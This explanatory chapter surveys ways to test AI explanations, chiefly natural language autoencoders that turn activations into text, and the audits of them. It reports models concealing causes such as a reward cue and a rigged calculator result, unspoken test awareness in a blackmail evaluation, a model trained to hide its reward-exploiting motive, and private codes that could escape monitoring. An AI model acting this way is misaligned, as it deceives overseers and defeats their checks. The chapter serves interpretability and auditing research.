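Simple causes can still do serious harm. A model can respond to a postcode without written reasoning, and that response can decide thousands of loans. A model that reviews software could let a security flaw through just by not mentioning it. METR's result is reassuring about behaviour that takes long reasoning, but it doesn't cover cases like these. Redwood Research found that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. If that continues, some clues that required a chain of thought in 2025 will soon not require one.

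### Predicting answers to altered questions

A cue experiment tests one cause the researcher already suspects. Counterfactual simulatability is a broader check. It measures how well someone who reads the model's explanation can predict the model's answers to altered versions of the question. The reader sees the explanation of only one answer, so the check measures what that explanation conveys, not what someone could learn from many transcripts.

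In the loan example, the reader receives "The applicant earns £40,000, so approve" and 20 altered applications. Ten have different incomes, and ten have the same income but a different postcode. Suppose the reader predicts all of the first ten decisions correctly and six of the second ten. The overall score is 80%, but all four errors are on applications with a different postcode. The alterations therefore have to include details that the explanation doesn't mention, and the evaluator should report results for each kind of alteration separately.

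The reader should also be free to say that the explanation supports no prediction. An explanation such as "I considered the application as a whole" is too vague to be proved wrong. The evaluator should record how many predictions the reader made as well as the share that were correct, because the share alone would not show this vagueness. As with transcripts, the evaluator should compare the score with that of a reader who has not seen the explanation.

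Other researchers edit the input until the model's answer changes, ask the model to explain the new answer, and check whether the explanation mentions the edit. In *NeuroFaith*, Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026) point out that the edit may not be the whole cause, because the model might base its new answer on another part of the altered text. They also object that such tests never examine what happens inside the model.

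### Looking for the explanation inside the model

NeuroFaith checks whether the concepts in an explanation also appear in the model's activations or affect its answer. The model answers before it explains, so the explanation can't have produced the answer and can only describe its causes, correctly or incorrectly.

In one example, researchers ask a model for the country of origin of the director of the film *Persona*. The model outputs "Sweden", with the explanation that the director was Ingmar Bergman. A second model extracts "Ingmar Bergman" from the explanation. The researchers then use a separate method to turn the first model's activations at the film's title into words, and they count the explanation as faithful if those words include Bergman's name.

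When an explanation names several concepts, its score is:

F = number of named concepts that pass the test / number of concepts named

When the models answered correctly, the person or thing named as the link appeared in the activations 48% of the time for the smallest Gemma-2 model and 69% of the time for the largest. The largest model named the correct link in 78% of its explanations, so some of them were probably factually correct without describing how it found the answer. But even this model answered only 22% of all the questions correctly, so these figures cover a minority of cases.

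The result depends heavily on how the researchers read the activations. The score for correct answers from the 9-billion-weight Gemma model was 29% in an earlier version of the paper, which used a different decoding method, and is 61% in the 2026 version. The model's accuracy also differs between the two versions, so the decoding method may not be the only reason. Bhan and colleagues warned in the earlier version that they might have searched too small a part of the network, so the model may have used a concept even if the search didn't find it.

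Finding a concept also doesn't prove that the model used it, as Geiger and colleagues showed for probes. For classification tasks, NeuroFaith therefore alters the activations associated with each concept an explanation names and measures whether the prediction changes. An explanation that names four concepts scores 75% if three of them affect the prediction when altered.

An explanation loses points on this score for naming false causes, but not for omitting real ones. The loan explanation names only income, and income does affect the decision, so it would score 100% despite the excluded postcodes. An evaluator can catch the omission only by adding the postcode to the list of concepts and testing it in the same way. If changing the activations associated with the postcode turns refusals into approvals, the explanation has left out a cause.

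## How natural language autoencoders turn activations into text and back

Checking an explanation against a model's activations requires a way to put those activations into words. Activation oracles learn to do this from examples where researchers already know something about what the activation contains. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in May 2026. NLAs can learn without that knowledge because they are scored during training on how closely they rebuild the activation.

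### The path of a single activation

The method uses three copies of the same language model. The target model is the one under study, and its weights stay fixed. The other two become the verbaliser, which writes the description, and the reconstructor, which rebuilds the activation. A round trip has four steps:

1. The target model reads some text, and a program saves its activation at one position in one layer, usually about two thirds of the way up. The program scales the activation to a length of 1, so only its direction counts.
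2. The verbaliser receives a written instruction to describe the contents of an activation. At one place in the instruction, the program puts in the saved activation (multiplied by a constant) instead of the list of numbers for a token.
3. The verbaliser writes four or five short passages, fewer than 500 tokens in all.
4. The reconstructor reads these passages and nothing else. It has only the target model's layers up to the one that the activation came from, plus a final adjustable calculation that converts its own activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

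The description is a natural-language bottleneck for the reconstructor, but the target model never reads it. Calling a description "used" can therefore mean that the reconstructor uses the text or that the target model uses what the text describes, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

### Measuring the reconstruction

Call the activation h and its reconstruction ĥ. Training tries to make the average squared distance between them small:

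L = E[‖h − ĥ‖²]

The expression inside the brackets takes the difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, squares it and adds up the results. E is the average over many activations and descriptions. To make the figure easier to interpret, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, h̄:

variance explained = 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

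Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 from it. If the NLA rebuilds them as (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), each squared error is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18, and the variance explained is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64.

A value of 0.64 leaves out 36% of the variation among activations, and that part may be important. The topic and style of a text probably account for much of the total variation, while something a safety researcher cares about, such as the model representing the conversation as a possible test, might account for very little. The value also doesn't measure what share of the statements in the description are true.

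### Training in two stages

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that training was unstable if the verbaliser and reconstructor began as plain copies of the target model. The verbaliser had never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. They therefore gave both models a warm start.

The researchers cut snippets of text at random points and saved the target model's activation at the last token. Claude Opus 4.5 then read each snippet and wrote a short analysis of the features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One snippet, about a purge at the Korean court in 1519, broke off at "the Annals of the Jos". Claude's analysis mentioned the formal style of a historical chronicle and the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty. The verbaliser learnt to produce such analyses from the activations, and the reconstructor learnt to produce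 the activations from the analyses. After this training, the reconstructions explained about 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude what the model "must be 'thinking about'", wording they admit is deliberately leading. Claude's analyses used short paragraphs with topic headings, and this style persists through the rest of training. A finished NLA's text may sound like an account of a model's thoughts partly because Claude's analyses did. The warm start makes the text readable, but the text's tone is not evidence that the account is faithful.

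The next stage, reinforcement learning, no longer needs Claude's analyses. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from each description, and descriptions that lead to smaller errors get higher rewards. If four descriptions lead to errors of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the one with 0.2 more probable and the one with 0.4 less probable. At the same time, gradient descent adjusts the reconstructor to reduce its error on the same descriptions. The two models therefore adapt to each other, as the summary and refund modules did.

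A penalty discourages the verbaliser from leaving its initial style:

penalty = β × E[log (p(z) / p₀(z))]

Here z is a description, p(z) is the current probability that the verbaliser gives it, p₀(z) is that probability after the warm start, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the penalty keeps the descriptions fluent, but writing quality still declined steadily. This may be partly because the reward used the logarithm of the error. Informal experiments without the logarithm gave much better writing at the same variance explained, though training was slower.

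Variance explained rose to between 0.6 and 0.8 in the NLAs that the developers evaluated. Each doubling of the number of training steps added roughly the same amount. The developers also released NLAs for several open models. The model card *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, by kitft, reports variance explained of 0.752 on the training data for the NLA of a model with 7 billion weights.

### What the objective leaves out

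Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that nothing in this objective requires a description to be readable or related in meaning to the activation. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while variance explained went up. They think that enough optimisation would probably lead the pair to a hidden code, although they have not observed this in their later runs.

The verbaliser could also earn a high reward by copying out the target model's input, since the reconstructor is a version of the target model and would compute a similar activation from the copy. The verbaliser has only 500 tokens, too few to copy many of the training texts in full, but its descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from the input.

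Fluent, original text can still be inaccurate. Šekrst and Geld (2026) object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify an activation, not that the description is accurate.

Chalnev made much the same point about his own method, a closely related system that he developed independently and described in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (2026). He used Qwen3-8B, an open model, and first trained it on about 50,000 examples, mainly questions about activations and predictions of nearby words. In the 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning that followed, the describing model wrote four candidate descriptions for each activation, and a penalty kept its output close to normal language. The rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means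 the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

Chalnev found that 95.7% of rebuilt activations were closer to their original than to any other activation in a pool of 1,000. Picking one item out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, though, and the descriptions were often wrong. When a word problem had Alice giving apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles. Chalnev concluded that the reward favours guesses about the surrounding text over good descriptions of the activation.

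The descriptions from his early system also left out information that the activations contained. After a sum with a two-digit answer, a simple probe could read the answer's first digit from the activation every time, but the descriptions contained that digit only 52% of the time and never gave the whole answer. Chalnev warned of the opposite failure too, in which the describing model could infer the sum from the activation and solve it itself, so that the description includes an answer the target model had not yet computed.

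### Rewording the descriptions

The verbaliser and reconstructor train together, so they could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for one with several versions of the paraphrase test. They shuffled the passages of a description, paraphrased them or translated them into French, then gave the result to the reconstructor. Variance explained fell only slightly each time, and the drop didn't grow as training went on.

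This is good evidence that the reconstructor uses features of the text that translation preserves, so a code in English synonyms or in the order of the passages can't be carrying much of the information. But paraphrase tests can't detect a code based on meaning. If a verbaliser mentions marbles whenever the input text is about apples, the French translation will still mention marbles.

Two other changes substantially reduced variance explained. One compressed the description to two or three sentences, and the other made it coherent by removing statements that contradicted each other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both changes remove information, so a loss is expected and isn't clear evidence of a code. That seems right for the short summaries. The other result is more troubling because contradictory statements can't all be true, yet including them apparently improved the reconstruction.

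### True and false statements about the input

To test whether the descriptions become more informative during training, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tasks in which they could anticipate what information an activation should contain. A grader tried to recover that information from the descriptions. Scores improved for all three Claude models tested, though sometimes only a little. On a set of classification questions, the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. These results support the claim that the descriptions contain true information about the input. They don't show that an NLA is needed for these tasks, since someone with the original input would probably do well on all of them.

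The same descriptions contain many false statements about it. The NLA for Opus 4.6 described activations from ordinary documents, and Claude Haiku 4.5 split each description into separate claims and compared them with the document. It sorted the claims into three levels:

| Level | Example from a text about Korean history |
|---|---|
| Themes | The content concerns records of the Joseon dynasty |
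| Names | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong |
| Details | An alleged quotation from the text |

Claims about themes were true more often than claims about specific details. Most false claims were still related to the document. For example, one description cited the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty. The document was about Korean historical records but didn't include that work.

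Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting a true claim did more damage on average than deleting a false one, which suggests that truth does help to increase the reward. But deleting a false claim related to the document did more damage than deleting an unrelated false one. A wrong title from the right dynasty may well help the reconstructor identify the dynasty, in which case training would keep rewarding the verbaliser for such titles.

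The rate of false claims stayed roughly level with longer training, although one would expect it to fall if true claims help more than false ones. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, even found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved in three open models.

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each document, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. Such repetition is weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, because the same verbaliser wrote all ten descriptions and neighbouring activations have much in common. The deletion test is an even weaker check on a particular claim, since its results were noisy for individual texts. Anthropic advises people to read the descriptions for themes and to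 confirm any finding by another method.

All of these checks concern the input, which anyone can look up. We need other evidence to check a claim that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects it is being tested.

### Editing a description to change the output

With an NLA, a researcher can intervene on a model by editing the description in English and having the reconstructor turn the change into numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet whose first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 usually ended the second line with "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of that line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

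They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor turned the original and the edited description into activations, and the difference between the two, Δ, gave the direction of the edit. They added this to the target model's real activation at the line break:

new activation = h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

The number α sets the size of the push relative to the activation's length. When α was 0.5 or more, the line no longer ended in "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

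The experiment supports the claim that the target model uses the content described, since changing that content predictably changes the rhyme. But the push was large, at half the activation's length, and the edited text contained the word "mouse". The push might have made the model more likely to write about mice whether or not it had been planning a rabbit. When the researchers instead replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, nothing changed in Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they used an NLA for the layer in which earlier research had located the plan.

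Another experiment avoids the problem of the planted word. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions also contained a line of code that gave a reward for even numbers. The model always chose an odd number without that line but nearly always chose an even one with it. It never mentioned the reward, although it appeared in the NLA's descriptions. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions of a single token, averaged the resulting directions, and added the average to the activation. Odd answers became more common, with a larger increase than when the researchers added a random direction in the same way, and every answer was still a number.

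The edited text did not favour any particular number, so planted words can't easily explain this result. It is therefore the better evidence that the model uses the described content for roughly what the words mean. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the set-up brittle. The model's preference for even numbers depended on small details of the prompt and on the size of the reward, and they apparently couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

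### Findings that other evidence confirmed

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in another language to messages written entirely in English. In one case, the model replied in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began, even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the message. The model still replied in Russian when "vodka" was changed to "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model was about to use and almost never any other foreign language.

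The researchers guessed that somebody had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for signs of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found such examples.

This is some of the strongest evidence that an NLA's text can be true about the model, because the guess was specific and the malformed examples existed independently of the NLA. It supports the broad theme that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, but not every sentence of every description. It also doesn't show how often such guesses are confirmed. Measuring that would require a record of every guess people make from NLA descriptions, including the unconfirmed ones.

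In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool and then relied on its own result. To check this, the researchers traced which components of the activations had contributed to the answer. A component for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and it outweighed a component for numbers ending in 92 that came from the tool.

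The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. The tracing supports the account of where 491 came from, but it doesn't show whether "deception" was the right word.

### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than it otherwise would. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer, the model declined in one transcript without mentioning a test. An NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

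To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a transcript as showing test awareness if a grading model found a reference to a test in any of the 50 descriptions. The grader's labels matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. They had to sample because each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a 10,000-token transcript would require generating five million tokens.

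Measured awareness of being tested exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own text. According to Anthropic, measured awareness was 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website.

The researchers chose 5% because 2 of 50 transcripts from everyday coding work, or 4%, also counted as aware. Both were about designing evaluations. With only 50 transcripts, the true rate for such work could be as high as about 14%, so a figure just above 5% is weak evidence. The figures of 16% and 26% are more convincing, particularly compared with the low rate in ordinary conversations.

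A larger difficulty is that nobody can directly observe whether a model takes something to be a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed conditions that should make this more or less likely. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic, measured awareness fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. They also pushed the activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and on six evaluations measured awareness rose and fell as predicted.

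These results support the claim that the descriptions are accurate for comparisons, so a higher figure on one evaluation than on another probably reflects a real difference in the activations. There is still some doubt about whether the verbaliser is reporting the target model's suspicion that it is being tested or forming its own. The verbaliser is a copy of Claude, so if it can tell from an activation that the text is a typical benchmark question, it may infer that this is a test. The researchers think this is less likely than if they had asked the target model directly, because the verbaliser receives a single activation rather than the whole conversation.

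The blackmail test also shows that the NLA's descriptions are incomplete. The model's responses openly mentioned a test more often than the descriptions did. The mention was one sentence in a long response, so random sampling usually missed it. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to that sentence did not mention a test.

### The auditing game

The developers also tested whether NLAs help someone who doesn't know what to look for. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had trained to have a hidden motive. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, for example, and dislike advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

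An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 could talk to this model and use tools. It won if it discovered that the model had learned that its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that, without access to the training data, the agent won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even when it had other tools for studying activations. In a typical win, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

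The improvement is large in relative terms, but the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had also extended the grading rules of an earlier version of the game to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports that they graded by hand. The NLA didn't significantly increase how many odd habits the agent found. It mainly helped the agent connect a habit with its cause.

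As Jacovi and Goldberg pointed out, an explanation can help people without being faithful. The verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden motive, so its weights already held some knowledge of the invented study. When a description mentioned the study, the information may have come from the activation, the verbaliser's weights or both. In any case, the description helps an auditor who wants to know whether the model has a hidden motive, but it doesn't establish what the model was computing when it chose chocolate.

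The choice of layer also mattered. The successful NLA described a layer just below the middle of the network. Descriptions from NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way up often mentioned particular biases, such as the one for chocolate, but never mentioned reward models. An auditor using only the higher layer would have received readable, partly true descriptions that omitted the motive behind the model's habits.

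## Auditing the explanations that natural language autoencoders write

The developers of NLAs released trained NLAs and their training code for open models, so other researchers can change one part of the method and see the effect. The audits below change the warm start, single claims in a description, or the questions that a reader tries to answer. Several of the auditors had worked on the original NLAs, which makes their unfavourable results a little more convincing.

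### Start the training from false descriptions

An auditor can replace Claude's analyses in the warm start with false ones, then check whether reinforcement learning corrects them. If good reconstruction required true descriptions, reinforcement learning would have to correct them.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, summarises an experiment of this kind on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers told Claude to find the features of each text that mattered most for predicting what comes next, and then to write something related to them but entirely false. About a workshop on arpilleras, a Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. One NLA learnt from such analyses and another from honest ones. Claude Opus 4.8 then split the descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and compared each claim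 with the text:

| Warm start | True claims after the warm start | True claims at the end | Variance explained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest analyses | 21% | 7.6% | 0.70 |
| False analyses | 0.08% | 0.7% | 0.68 |

Starting from false explanations barely worsened the NLA's reconstructions, yet 99.3% of its claims were untrue of the text. Judged by variance explained, the two NLAs were about equally good, although the one started from true explanations made true claims eleven times as often. Reinforcement learning also made that NLA's claims less accurate while its reconstructions improved.

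Some false or irrelevant statements did disappear. In another run, every analysis in the warm start ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", and the sentence disappeared from the descriptions within the first 100 of about 780 rounds of reinforcement learning. When Claude instead included praise of Carthage throughout the analyses, 9% of descriptions still mentioned the city after 100 rounds, and 0.2% did at the end. Descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and praise of Carthage used some of them without giving the reconstructor any information about the activation. Training therefore removes statements that don't help reconstruction, but false statements that do help can remain.

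The researchers suggest two reasons why. First, a few true details may be enough for reconstruction, because even the false analyses nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start covered only the end of the text reached 0.67. Second, the false claims may follow a pattern that the reconstructor can learn, for instance if texts about textiles reliably lead to false claims about weaving. To find out how much each contributes, an auditor could swap the false claims between descriptions while leaving the passage about the last word in place. If the reconstructions hardly got worse, that would suggest they depend mostly on that passage.

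This was a small model, and even its honestly started NLA was much less truthful than the developers' NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. In the developers' test, 64% of claims about themes, 28% of claims about names and 24% of claims about details were true, although the NLA explained only 61% of the variance. The researchers also called claims "plausible" instead of "true", because a claim that is wrong about the text might still describe something in the model's computation. That seems unlikely for the Portuguese fishing villages, but comparing the claims with the text can't rule it out.

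### Flip one claim at a time

A description as a whole may allow a good reconstruction even if most of its claims contribute nothing. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, checks the claims individually:

1. Rebuild the activation from the description and score the result.
2. Change one specific claim to something that contradicts it, such as the name of one Korean king to that of another, and leave the rest alone.
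3. Rebuild the activation and score it again.
4. If the score falls by more than a chosen threshold, count the claim as one that the reconstruction depends on.

The score allows for the fact that any two activations of a model are somewhat alike:

score = (s − s₀) / (1 − s₀)

Here s is the cosine similarity between a reconstruction and its own activation, and s₀ is the average similarity between reconstructions and the wrong activations. If s is 0.92 and s₀ is 0.5, the score is 0.84.

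A released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B also got that score, which looks good, but when Dingeto flipped 1,517 of its specific claims, the score fell by more than 0.05 for only 2.1% of them and by more than 0.02 for only 4.2%. Rewording the descriptions hardly affected the score, while hiding their content words made it collapse. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely on the general subject, which many words convey together, and seldom on a particular fact.

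The 2% is a lower bound. In a control test where the activation definitely contained a topic, Dingeto's method detected it only 28% of the time. Flipping one claim also misses any fact that the description states twice, so an auditor should change every mention at once. Conversely, an edit that alters more than its target can inflate the rate several times over.

Many of the specific facts may not have been in the activation. After subtracting chance performance, probes recovered them about a third as well as they recovered the general subject. If a fact is missing, a verbaliser that has learnt to write detailed sentences will invent one. However, the target model's next-token predictions reflected some of these facts, so the probes may have missed some of the information in the activation.

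### Private codes in a setting with known truth

With ordinary text, nobody knows exactly what an activation contains. Dingeto therefore also wrote artificial stories and marketplace scenes by filling slots in a fixed template, and trained small NLAs on them. This made it possible to check both whether a claim was true and whether the reconstruction depended on it:

| Claim | Flipping it harms the reconstruction | Flipping it makes no difference |
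|---|---|---|
| True | The reconstructor uses a true statement | The statement is true but the reconstructor doesn't need it |
| False | Possibly a private code | An invention that the score doesn't penalise |

Private codes developed in all five standard training runs. In an invented example, the verbaliser might write "mirror" whenever a story contained a lamp, and the reconstructor might learn to treat "mirror" as a sign of a lamp. In one marketplace code, the word filled a slot for something the target model had not yet read when the activation was saved, so the verbaliser must have been using the word to pass on something else.

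To confirm that these were codes, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a reconstructor that had not been trained with the verbaliser. This is the independent reader test with a model as the reader. For the slots with codes, the share of claims that the reconstruction depended on fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims kept their influence, so the new reconstructor wasn't simply worse overall. The result was nearly the same with a reconstructor trained on differently phrased sentences.

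This is good evidence that the training objective can produce private codes, but it comes from tiny artificial worlds. Dingeto attributes the released NLA's poor result to details missing from the activation, not to a private code.

The obvious remedies failed. When Dingeto rewarded the verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction depended on, the verbaliser earned more reward by rearranging its sentences, but the separate claim-by-claim audit showed no improvement. Training the target model to bring its activations closer to their reconstructions erased information from the activations.

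Dingeto's proposed remedy, called RECAP, also trains the target model, but towards facts that someone has chosen in advance. Small linear predictors try to read these facts from the activation, and their errors count in the model's training:

total error = error in predicting text + w × error in reading the chosen facts

The number w sets the weight of the second part. In the artificial worlds, separately trained probes then recovered the chosen facts every time, new NLAs stated them almost perfectly, and no codes appeared. The target model became very slightly worse at predicting text. On Pythia-160M, a small model trained on ordinary text, probes again recovered the chosen content well, but a new verbaliser stated it correctly only 44% to 46% of the time, compared with close to zero without RECAP.

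RECAP needs labelled examples of whatever the developers want to be readable. They can label which words occur in a text, but they can't label a motive they don't know about. An auditor who receives a finished model also can't apply RECAP without changing the model they are auditing.

### Ask questions that an auditor would ask

An NLA that makes many false claims could still help someone learn something important about a model. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-8B using questions with checkable answers.

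One set of questions was about the writer of a text: a blogger's age, the native language of someone writing in English, or when an author wrote a piece of prose. Bazzani and Mossing removed documents that gave the answer away. They then asked Qwen each question in 32 wordings, once with the document and once with NLA descriptions of a few activations from it. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

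They conclude that Qwen's activations contain knowledge that it can't report when asked. But the verbaliser had also been trained on analyses by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model, so it may have learnt to draw conclusions about writers that Qwen doesn't draw. An auditor could check this by training a copy of Qwen to write the same analyses directly from the text. If its analyses helped as much as the NLA's descriptions, the improvement would not be evidence of hidden knowledge. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the documents alone, so this evaluation would show little for a model that capable.

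Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether NLA descriptions reveal why Qwen made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked the correct option, followed by one in which the square marked a wrong option. They asked the last question five times with the square and five times without it. They attributed an error to the square if Qwen chose the marked option with the square but answered correctly without it, and to something else if Qwen gave the same wrong answer in both cases. They collected 438 errors of each kind, matched for difficulty, and had Claude judge from an NLA description which kind each error was.

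All their evaluations, including this one, improved in the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, neither further training nor changes to the NLA improved the judgements about hints. Between rounds 100 and 500, reconstruction kept improving, but descriptions less often revealed the period of a text and less often named a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had answered without writing out its reasoning. Their ability to reveal a secret word kept improving for most of the training. Developers therefore can't use variance explained to decide when to stop training. They need to test for the kind of information that an auditor will look for.

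Bazzani and Mossing consider several reasons why useful information might be missing from the descriptions. It may not be in the activation, it may be there but contribute too little to the reconstruction for training to reward mentioning it, or the verbaliser may not have learnt to report it yet. For the hints, they lean towards the first explanation, partly because of another team's result.

### Predict the effect of editing a prompt

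Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find its causes. In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a small program that picks random numbers using a function with inputs named "max" and "min". The model gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b".

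They turned such experiments into a test. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult an NLA, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a few labelled features. None of these tools improved its predictions over reading the conversation alone. The result was the same when models from two other companies made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had searched overnight for better ways to use each tool.

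The descriptions sometimes led Opus 4.8 to a correct prediction, for example by revealing an association that the target model had memorised, but they misled it about as often. They usually mentioned both the feature that the edit would change and the behaviour in question, but they stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

This may be a limit of activations, not just of NLAs. An activation results from processing one prompt, while the effect of a different prompt also depends on the model's weights. In ordinary conversations, a capable reader can often guess the cause from the text. In the auditing game with Claude Haiku 3.5, the conversation didn't reveal the hidden motive, so the activations could offer something new, which helps explain why NLAs did better there. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the predictor change anything inside the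 target model, so their result doesn't cover using an edited description to change an activation.

### Reward true claims

False claims are easier to reduce than missing causes. Bazzani and Mossing continued training their improved NLAs for 50 more rounds with an extra reward. Claude checked each description against the text so far and against four continuations written by the model, then gave it a score s from 1 to 9:

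reward = reward for reconstruction + β × (s − 5) / 4

The researchers set β so that the two parts mattered about equally. Accuracy improved substantially, and the only notable loss was that the NLAs became worse at reporting concepts injected into the activations.

When Bazzani and Mossing applied such a reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. One text announced a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola University in Chicago. The NLA trained with the reward throughout described it only as an academic event, probably at a university. This description is more accurate but gives an auditor very little information. A check on accuracy should therefore measure both the number and the share of specific claims that are true.

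Claude was told to ignore claims it couldn't check, including those about the model's inner state. The reward may therefore make descriptions more reliable about the text but not about the model's motives. A reader who finds every checkable detail correct could easily put too much trust in the claims that can't be checked.

### Choose which activations to describe

The choice of activations affects what an auditor finds. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which the model invented a result without admitting it. The autoencoder's descriptions sometimes included phrases such as "mock license records". Averaging the activations across the invented passage made such signs more common, because they were spread throughout it. Averaging made secret words appear less often, because they showed up mainly at the start of the model's reply.

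In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program that uses the structure of the conversation, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or the reply, to choose which tokens to describe. On three of four datasets, describing 5% of the tokens found the threat almost as often as describing all of them. But training the program required labelled examples of the threat, so an auditor who doesn't know what to look for couldn't train it this way.

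### Does a description explain what an activation does?

Šekrst and Geld give a reason why a description can allow good reconstruction of an activation and still explain it poorly. They imagine a description with two claims, first that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to recover the activation. If so, deleting the second would not change the reconstruction score. Replacing the second with a claim that the model is guessing the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction.

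They contrast this with an experiment on Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model appeared to represent Texas before it answered "Austin". Researchers replaced the part of the computation that seemed to represent Texas with one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This probably would not have happened if they had misinterpreted that part, whereas reconstructing an activation does not test what the activation does.

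The developers' claim-deletion results fit this argument, since false claims close to the subject helped the reconstruction more than unrelated false claims did. But every deleted claim was about the input text, so the developers didn't test claims about what the activation was for.

The argument shows that a high score doesn't guarantee a correct explanation, but not that explanations are usually wrong. If a model's activations differ depending on whether it plans to end a line with "rabbit" or "mouse", a description that names the right plan may also be the best way to identify the activation. The true explanation would then score higher than a false one. Only experiments can show how often this happens.

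Šekrst and Geld also propose a weaker reading of the developers' editing experiment, in which changing "reward" to "penalty" made the model choose more odd numbers. The edit may have acted like a new instruction that even numbers lose points. In that case the activation affected the choice, but it could have been a representation of the instructions or a simple tendency towards certain outputs, rather than a belief about the reward.

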